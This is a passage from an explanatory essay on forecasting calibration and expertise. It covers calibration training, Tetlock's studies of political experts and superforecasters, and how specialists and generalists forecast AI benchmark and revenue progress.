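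Economists also have few cases to learn from. Someone who forecasts the weather daily sees 20 results in three weeks, but an economist who forecasts annual growth needs 20 years to see as many, and several of those may reflect the same recession.

### What practice and training change

People can learn to use probabilities quite quickly if someone scores them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

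The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. People probably learned what it feels like to be 70% sure of a certain kind of answer, which would explain why they learned so fast and why the training didn't always carry over to other tasks.

Stronger evidence about forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. The sponsors had chosen questions that seemed hard to predict. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

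The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and gave some of them an hour of training in probability before they started. They advised these volunteers to look up how often similar events had happened, average different opinions and beware of overconfidence.

| Volunteers | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
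| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

One hour of training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the effect lasted the whole forecasting year. The training worked more by lowering confidence than by raising accuracy, and lowering confidence helps only people who are overconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a 2024 study by Kelly and Mandel in which calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones less confident on some tasks.

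As a question's closing date approached and more information came in, the volunteers' accuracy and confidence rose together, though confidence was always slightly higher. The readers of Joseph Kidd's case study had become more confident but no more accurate. One likely reason is that the volunteers' information was more useful, since the passage of time alone can settle much of a question about whether something will happen by December.

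But the volunteers were still too confident when they felt certain. Forecasts made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time, less often than forecasts made with 95% confidence, which came true 90% of the time. The 100% forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened. Volunteers who considered themselves expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated than others.

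Moore and colleagues compare the volunteers to weather forecasters. In the last week of each question, the volunteers' average Brier score was 0.14, close to the 0.13 that Murphy and Winkler's meteorologists achieved for next-day rain. The small gap between the volunteers' confidence and accuracy is better evidence of calibration than this comparison, because a Brier score also depends on how predictable the questions are, and many political questions are nearly settled a week before they close.

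People with three years of experience in the tournament were no better calibrated than people with one. This is the most puzzling result, because the volunteers saw their scores regularly and should have improved if feedback made them good. Moore and colleagues still suspect that feedback mattered, along with knowing that someone would score every forecast, but they admit that their data provide little evidence. Perhaps the volunteers learned most of what they could from feedback in the first few months, as the people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments did after one session. The volunteers were also unusually well educated and keen, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

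### Do the conditions explain too much?

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified. A sceptic could reply that people usually specify these conditions after seeing how the experts did, inferring a regular environment and good feedback from success, and the lack of one or the other from failure. The economists in the survey, for example, had years of regular feedback, but a defender of the theory can explain their poor performance by calling that feedback too slow.

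Kahneman and Klein come close to reasoning this way. They write that nobody knew in advance whether Philip Tetlock's political experts would beat ordinary newspaper readers at long-range forecasts. When the experts did not, Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible.

Evidence from prediction markets fits poorly with the idea that regular, quick feedback produces good calibration. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measures their calibration with a number that equals 1 when prices are about right, falls below 1 when they are too extreme and exceeds 1 when they are too close to 50%. In the last 48 hours before the outcome, weather markets scored between 0.69 and 0.97. Political markets scored between 0.93 and 1.83 and were too cautious at almost every distance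 from the outcome. Weather is the standard example of a field with regular patterns and quick feedback, so its prices should have been among the best calibrated. The reason may be that traders are not meteorologists, but that explanation was also reached after the fact.

Researchers can test the theory more fairly by measuring how regular a field is without looking at its experts, for example by checking how well a statistical model predicts outcomes from the same information. Tsai and colleagues' model predicted football games better than the experts did, so the games were more predictable than the experts' results suggested. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in only 8. In those 63 studies, at least, unpredictability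 can't explain all of the professionals' errors. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that people have trouble finding weak signs and using them consistently. If so, people need an environment with strong signs, which is a more demanding and more testable condition than regularity alone.

Another fair test is to compare the same people on different tasks. If the theory is right, they should be better calibrated where feedback is quicker. This was true of the economists, who were overconfident about distant growth but not about growth in the coming months. The evidence is imperfect because near-term forecasts are also easier, and people tend to be less overconfident on easier questions.

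Experiments that give people feedback avoid the problem of explaining results afterwards, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training shows that feedback can improve calibration. But the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were well calibrated from the start, on political questions that seem to meet the conditions poorly. The conditions are therefore a reasonable guide to where experience will make people skilled, but a less reliable one to who will be well calibrated.

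### Following the news as practice

People who follow current events closely get less useful practice than weather forecasters. They can learn from questions that recur, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. But they may see a country change leaders only two or three times in 20 years, each time for different reasons.

The feedback is also incomplete, much as it was for the doctors. If a follower expects ten governments to fall this year and two do, those two will get heavy news coverage. Few journalists will write about the eight that survived, so the follower may remember the two good predictions and forget the false alarms.

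Feedback on short-term judgements can even make long-term ones worse. Kahneman thinks finance professionals and intelligence analysts become overconfident partly because they get plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. Someone who follows politics and correctly expects a minister to resign this week may feel equally sure about who will be in power in five years.

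In a fast-changing field, what people learn from a result may no longer apply by the time they learn it. Suppose sales of a new product double every year, from 10,000 to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, and someone who follows the product always expects next year's sales to equal the latest figure. Each January they see that their forecast was too low and raise it by the full error, but the new forecast is again only half of actual sales. If the figures come out a year late, the forecast is only a quarter of actual sales. This person learns from every result, yet their forecasts are still predictably too low. They could instead assume that sales will keep doubling, which works until growth slows down.

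The lesson from one event can also be wrong for the next. Experts predicted too many cases in the 2014 Ebola outbreak and too few in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Recchia and colleagues. An epidemiologist who had learned from Ebola to lower their estimates would have done even worse in 2020. A more useful lesson would have been to give wider ranges, because the British experts' 75% ranges for COVID-19 contained the outcome less than half the time.

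A more basic problem is that most followers never write down a forecast. Events sometimes surprise them, which gives them some feedback on their knowledge but none on their calibration. Someone who thought an election result "fairly likely" can't find out whether the things they consider fairly likely happen 60% or 90% of the time unless they have a list of them. Seeing outcomes is not enough by itself. The eight Salt Lake City forecasters of 1951 soon knew whether it had rained, but their probabilities were still too high. Bridge players may manage without a list because each bid, unlike reading the news, commits them to a prediction that is tested within minutes.

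Keeping a record takes little effort. Someone who wrote down four forecasts a week would have 200 within a year, as many as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made before the feedback that taught them most. To get results that soon, they would have to choose questions that resolve quickly, and what they learned might not carry over to questions that take longer.

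## Specialists and generalists in political forecasting

Most people who follow politics never keep a record of how their own predictions turn out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock kept one for people whose work involved some forecasting. Between 1984 and 2004, he collected their numerical forecasts about politics and economics and checked them against what happened. The resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), raises serious doubts about how much a specialist's training adds to ordinary close attention. It doesn't show that specialists know no more about the future than anyone else, though people often cite it as proof of that, and specialists have done better in some later studies.

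### Twenty years of predictions

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes the participants as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of work in their fields. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity because professionals were wary of taking part. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that, because of this anonymity, the 284 experts had no public contest to win and the study gave them little reason to do their best.

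A typical question offered three possible outcomes. In Collins's example, economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes, so seven points meant a probability of 70%. They made about 29,000 predictions, which Tetlock compared with several alternatives.

| Compared with | How the average expert did |
|---|---|
| Giving each outcome a third | Slightly better |
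| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |
| Assuming that recent trends continue | Slightly worse |
| Statistical models | Much worse |

The experts were also overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

### Barely beating a chimpanzee

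Tetlock compared assigning a probability of one third to each of three possible outcomes to the guesses of a chimpanzee throwing darts. This strategy is harder to beat than it sounds. Exactly one of the three outcomes always happens, so someone who gives each a third is perfectly calibrated on every question without knowing anything. Their Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, is always 0.222.

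Suppose an expert forecasting a question with three possible outcomes gives 60% to the one they favour and 20% to each of the others. Their score, where lower is better, is 0.08 when the favourite happens and about 0.35 when it doesn't. If they pick the right outcome 45% of the time, they know something about the subject, since guessing would be right 33% of the time. Yet their average score is 0.227, slightly worse than the 0.222 they would get by giving every outcome the same probability. They would have to be right 47% of the time to match that, and an expert who gives their favourite 90% would have to be right 62% of the time.

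Tetlock's experts would pass that last test, because their 90% predictions came true about 70% of the time. Their narrow win over the chimpanzee means only that their resolution was slightly larger than their calibration error, not that they knew almost nothing.

The choice of questions also made the experts look worse. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out the questions experts agree on, which they would find dumb. In another Econlib post (2007), he called the questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The three answer options also helped the chimpanzee by building in some of the experts' knowledge. Collins notes that nobody could lose points by predicting that an economy would grow by a million per cent, because that was not an option.

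Adding easy questions would make the experts look much better than the chimpanzee, even if their skill stayed the same. Suppose experts score 0.21 on 100 disputed questions, just ahead of the chimpanzee's 0.222. Add 100 questions on which they give a 96% probability to the outcome that happens, and their average score falls to about 0.105, while the chimpanzee's stays at 0.222.

This is a good reason not to dismiss what experts agree on, but it helps less with the questions people usually ask them, which tend to be disputed. Collins also thinks it is fairer to compare the experts with the rule that recent trends continue, which forecast better than they did. Many questions that are easy for experts would also be easy to answer with that rule.

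Tetlock has since rejected the popular version of his results, that experts forecast no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner explain that the average expert did little better than guessing on many questions, but not all. The experts did best on questions about the next year and came close to chance on questions three to five years ahead. In a later study of long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues write that his original book "did not show" that experts do no better than chance.

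The popular version kept spreading after *Superforecasting* corrected it in 2015. In 2016 Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited the earlier book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock calls this a "somewhat dangerous misreading". The undergraduates' results suggest that experts can be badly overconfident and still be much better informed than the people who want to ignore them.

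### Specialists outside their own fields

Participants forecast events both inside and outside their specialities, and on average did about equally well on both. Tetlock called people who forecast outside their own field "dilettantes". The term has misled many readers, and Tetlock's book doesn't define it until the last appendix. Gavin Leech, who wrote *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) with Misha Yagudin for the research consultancy Arb, remembered the book as showing that top generalists match experts. When he checked, he found that the dilettantes were themselves experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their exact area.

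Specialists on China forecast events in Latin America about as well as specialists on Latin America did. This is surprising because the Latin America specialists had spent years on the subject. But both groups were highly educated and presumably followed world news.

In a passage that Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*, Tetlock concludes more broadly that there is no reason to think distinguished academics read emerging situations better than journalists or "attentive readers of the New York Times". Gardner and Tetlock likewise suggest that extra knowledge stops helping much at about the level of a careful reader of *The Economist*, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing.

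Tetlock compared specialists, professionals from other fields and undergraduates. He based his remark about newspaper readers on how well the professionals did outside their specialities. The remark may well be right, but someone with a doctorate in political science has more background than most newspaper readers, including some idea of how governments usually behave. The undergraduates' poor results show that some kind of background matters a lot, but not whether it is reading the news, general education or being older.

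Both specialists and dilettantes overestimated the probability of change and underestimated the probability of things staying as they were, but specialists did so by more, according to the investment writer LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*. An outsider could have corrected for some of this bias by shifting every forecast towards no change.

The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, finds these results unsurprising. He argues that Tetlock chose experts for their factual knowledge of a subject, not their command of theory and method, and that people can know many facts without knowing how to make predictions from them. Knowing what generally makes governments tighten or loosen control, he argues, may be more useful for predicting a change in China's human rights policy than knowing about China. He pushes this argument a little too hard, since much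 of his article defends the record of his own forecasting models. But it would explain why specialists gained so little from forecasting in their own field, and why statistical models beat them.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and television

The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they specialised in. Tetlock called the two extremes of thinking style hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and often argue with themselves. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were more likely to write "moreover" and foxes "however".

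Foxes, who draw on many ideas, had better calibration and resolution than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. Hedgehogs as a group did worse than chance, and they did especially badly on long-range questions in their own fields. More knowledge seems to have helped them mainly to defend a theory. Their forecasts in their own fields are the clearest example of Tetlock's finding, reported by Menand, that knowing a lot can make a person less reliable.

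Part of the reason is how they reacted to results. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an event would be if their view of a situation was right, and how likely if it was wrong. He could then work out how much the outcome should change their minds. When a forecast failed, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. LeCompte reports that when a forecast succeeded, foxes made 60% of it and hedgehogs 80%.

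Suppose a fox and a hedgehog each give their favourite theory a 50% chance of being true. One failed prediction should lower this to 30%, and one equally informative success should bring it back to 50%.

| | Start | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Fox | 50% | 38% | 51% |
| Hedgehog | 50% | 46% | 63% |

Feedback only helps forecasters who count their failures as fully as their successes. A hedgehog, a forecaster who relies on one big theory, may see that theory be right once and wrong once, give more weight to the success, and end up believing the theory more than before. Someone who reacts like this can follow a field for decades, see every result and grow steadily surer of a theory that does no better than a coin flip.

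Both foxes and hedgehogs tended to estimate probabilities as if their own reading of a situation were certain to be correct. Suppose an expert is 75% sure of their reading, and an event has a 90% chance if they are right and a 10% chance if they are wrong. They should give the event a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. An expert who ignores the chance of being wrong would say 90%. This 20-point gap happens to match the one Tetlock found between the experts' confidence and the outcomes, although other mistakes could produce it too.

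Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. When Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the possibilities into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions, the total rose to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes. Each story seemed plausible once they had imagined it. LeCompte reports that the effect was stronger for specialists than for dilettantes, and stronger for scenarios of change. People who follow a field closely have plenty of material for such stories, which may be one reason they expect too much change.

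The experts the public hears from are also unrepresentative. Those who appeared in the media more often were more overconfident. Tetlock's explanation in the interview is that producers have to choose between guests, and one who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than one who thinks things will probably stay as they are. Being on television might also encourage people to sound more certain. In either case, television viewers will see worse calibration than is normal among specialists.

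### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups to forecast changes that usually take decades. Participants gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022.

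Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with well-educated participants who did not specialise in the subject. The table splits both groups' scores into Murphy's terms, averaged over the three periods.

| Subject | Group | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
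| Borders | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Borders | Others | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons. Their calibration was nearly the same as the others', so almost all of their advantage came from resolution, which was twice as high. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, and the small difference in the table could easily be chance.

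When specialists put a country's chance of getting nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for nonspecialists. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the opposite, that specialists would raise too many false alarms. Specialists also missed fewer real cases. On borders, both groups' warnings were wrong about a quarter of the time.

These results are based on very few people and events. The 1988 exercise had 13 forecasters, including four nuclear specialists, and the 1997 exercise had 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. Forecasters judged about one country a minute on a scale with no steps between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

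Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The statistical test behind the specialists' advantage treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, even though a country that tests a bomb within five years has also done so within 10 and 25. If most specialists shared a few correct ideas about South Asia and North Korea, the test would count the same success many times. The specialists' advantage is probably real, but it is much less certain than the test implies.

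Tetlock and colleagues think nuclear specialists did well because they could base their forecasts on a few decisive facts. A country is more dangerous if it has an active weapons programme, feels that its existence is at risk, and can't be dissuaded by alliances or sanctions. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The pattern of forecasts suggests that other specialists reasoned in the same way and that outsiders did not. Nobody seems to have an equally good short list of facts for predicting when borders will change.

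A sceptic could object that the specialists were just keeping up with news about nuclear weapons, and that anyone who did so could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists were still ahead when only the hard cases were compared. But if the objection is partly right, it supports the value of attention, because a newspaper reader who followed this one subject closely could have matched people who had made a career of it.

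The specialists' good record also depends on there having been no nuclear war. In 1997, they gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, while the others gave it 13%, so the specialists scored better when none occurred. Had such a war broken out before 2007, their combined score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 compared with 0.73. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war are weak evidence about which figure was more reasonable, because nuclear war was unlikely under both.

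### The claim about intelligence analysts

With the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock tried to find out how good forecasts could get. Its volunteers were well calibrated even on hard political questions. From 2011, the project competed against four other research teams in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence, and won. *Forecasting Tournaments* reports that its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Each year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into special teams and called them superforecasters.

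Many people have heard that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information by 30%. If true, this would be strong evidence against the value of expertise, because generalists using only public news would have beaten specialists with far better sources. The claim first appeared in a 2013 newspaper column by David Ignatius, after someone leaked early results. People usually cite a 2015 document by Seth Goldstein and colleagues for it, and Leech and Yagudin closely examined the comparison in that document.

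Goldstein and colleagues compared forecasts on 139 questions that both the project's volunteers and intelligence analysts had answered. The analysts used a prediction market on a classified network, and the project's best method had about 35% less error than this market. But that method was a formula that combined recent forecasts from selected volunteers, gave more weight to people with better records and other promising traits, and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. The last step can help because when several people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined reasons may justify a higher forecast.

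| The project's forecasts | Compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best formula for combining volunteers | About 35% less error |
| The volunteers' own prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average of the volunteers | Notably worse |
| Superforecasters alone | Not tested |

The second row compares the people most fairly, because both groups used a market, and it shows hardly any difference. Leech and Yagudin conclude that at least part of the 35% came from the formula, and that it might have helped the analysts just as much. The project's own figures make this plausible. *Forecasting Tournaments* attributes a 35% gain over simple averaging to better statistics, and only about a tenth of the project's advantage over the other teams to recruiting and keeping better forecasters.

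Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best formula after seeing the results, which usually makes the chosen formula look better than it is. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so picking it afterward probably explains little of the gap.

A commenter named Tim Oliver noticed a more basic problem. The winning formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin at first defended the usual description, because project members had written in a 2017 paper that superforecasters beat the analysts by roughly 30%. He then asked Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Its representative confirmed that the comparison had included no group made up only of superforecasters, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their review.

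Oliver also doubted that anyone could say how much of the gap came from the formula. The volunteers received gift cards for their work, and analysts may give secret information too much weight. Another commenter, Christian Ruhl, questioned whether the analysts were acting as specialists. They chose their own questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The comparison is therefore little evidence about either superforecasters or specialists.

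Warren Hatch replied for Good Judgment that it is hard to draw conclusions about superforecasters from research that mostly doesn't include them. He added that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together. His first point is fair, but it applies equally to the 30% claim, which Good Judgment had promoted on its website. The evidence leaves open whether superforecasters are better or worse than analysts.

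Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compare skilled forecasters with specialists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. An unpublished extension of that study was the only one they found that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. That advantage is far less than 30%, and small enough that it could disappear in another sample.

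### Social change and COVID-19

The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, tested social scientists on their own subjects in two tournaments. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports the results. Teams received past data and predicted monthly figures for measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

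But teams whose members had published on the topic were more accurate, while considering themselves expert made no such difference. People who have published on a topic have usually worked with the relevant figures, whereas someone can feel expert after years of reading about polarisation without having seen how little the numbers change from year to year. The result is only a correlation, and teams with publications may have differed in other ways, but it fits what the Good Judgment Project found about volunteers who considered themselves expert on a question.

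The comparison with the public is a little unfair to the scientists, because combining hundreds of guesses cancels many individual errors, and a single member of the public would have been less accurate. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter's study of COVID-19 compared individual experts with individual laypeople. The British experts did clearly better, though their ranges were still much too narrow.

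Together with the results for health professionals in Leech and Yagudin's review, this suggests that whether specialists forecast better depends heavily on whom they are compared with. Medical experts beat the general public, even its most numerate quarter, but only matched people who had chosen to spend their time forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about their own work, noting that a researcher can make expertise look more or less valuable by choosing a weaker or stronger comparison group.

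### Attention and credentials

The studies that find no advantage for specialists mostly compare them with other attentive people. Tetlock's dilettantes were professionals with a broad interest in world affairs. Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) and reported that they knew more about politics than most people. Specialists have most easily beaten undergraduates and the general public, many of whom presumably paid little attention to the subject.

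Together, these results suggest that attention improves forecasts a good deal at first and then much less, and that a credential adds little for someone who already follows the news carefully. But none of these studies measured attention directly or randomly assigned people to follow the news. The people who follow politics most closely also tend to be better educated and more interested in being right, so the early gain could come partly from those differences.

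Credentials still help where specialists know something that careful readers don't. The nuclear specialists knew which few facts mattered, and the social scientists with publications probably knew the data. In the Bright Line Watch surveys, scholars of American politics were more accurate than political scientists from other subfields. In each case, the specialists' knowledge bore directly on the question. Years of work on the exact subject of a question are a much stronger sign of such knowledge than a doctorate in political science.

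The direction of specialists' errors is hard to predict. Tetlock says in the interview that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The book's experts fit the first half of this rule, but the long-range forecasts fit it badly. Over both five and 25 years, participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders. An outsider who assumed that specialists always overestimate change would have corrected the border forecasts in the wrong direction.

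Attention to a field is also different from attention to a question. Tetlock and Gardner describe Bill Flack, a superforecaster and retired US Department of Agriculture employee who has answered about 300 forecasting questions. He may well not have known what the Shanghai Free Trade Zone was when he saw a question about it. He looks such things up, weighs the arguments and settles on a number. A China specialist would start out knowing far more, but might answer from memory in about a minute, which is how long Tetlock's long-range forecasters spent on each country. An hour spent on the question could be worth more than the specialist's head start, though researchers would have to give specialists and generalists the same hour to test this.

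## Specialists and generalists on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave specialists and superforecasters the same questions and about four months to work on them. Some questions were about artificial intelligence, which then improved faster than most participants expected. The specialists came closer than the superforecasters, although the superforecasters had better general track records.

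### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. They made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and tried to change each other's minds. They gave their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

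| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models were behind all four results, so the evidence is closer to a single comparison favouring the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1 in their favour, but that would be valid only if the questions were unrelated.

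Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants.

One reason for the tie is that the specialists did worse on green technology, where both groups expected too much.

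| In 2024 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air (million tonnes) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In all six cases, the specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. The specialists may have known more about AI, or they may expect fast progress everywhere and have been right about AI by luck.

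Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about slow-moving figures or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that the current trend would continue.

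The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and the risks they saw by 2100 were all close to zero, so the institute could not use that accuracy to judge whose views on long-run dangers deserve more trust, as it had also hoped to do. Some of the disagreement will be settled before 2100. For example, specialists gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

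### A crowd that chose itself

The Forecasting Research Institute had chosen its participants for their knowledge or accuracy. The 421 people who took a survey about AI in 2025 had mostly volunteered after seeing it on social media or in the newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. Almost three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents followed AI closely and probably expected more of it than almost any other group.

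Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
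| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged these forecasts mostly good, except the one for Cybench. That judgment is slightly generous on OSWorld, because Epoch AI made it before the recorded result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%.

A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some pointed out that the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in past scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Only someone who knew the industry would think of this argument, and it seems to have made their forecasts worse.

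The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025, a year away. Epoch AI puts the median before the announcement about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median after it about 10 points above. The overall figure of 40% combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were slightly too high.

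Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer 70% to 87% of the time, and 81% on average, which is excellent calibration. But only about two in five respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, asked readers of his website for forecasts about AI and found that their ranges were too narrow, which is the more familiar error.

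The crowd did much worse at forecasting revenue. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the actual figure. The survey form had listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, but that was based on OpenAI numbers from August 2024, and revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year.

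The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the form. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 3.4 instead gives about $22 billion, so a little under half of the error came from starting with an outdated figure, and the rest from expecting too little growth.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who think about AI every day may find it hard to imagine how rarely others do.

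### Forecasts that expired early

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI every month. The panel includes specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Of the 277 specialists who answered in August and September 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Many of the specialists therefore specialise in AI's effects more than in how it works.

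Most of LEAP's questions won't be resolved for years, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. In late 2025, the median specialist expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a very hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

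That score is less certain than it sounds, because it comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least five right about 5% of the time. The four best earlier models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The specialists expected progress to be slower than it was, but they were probably off by less than the five years the percentages suggest.

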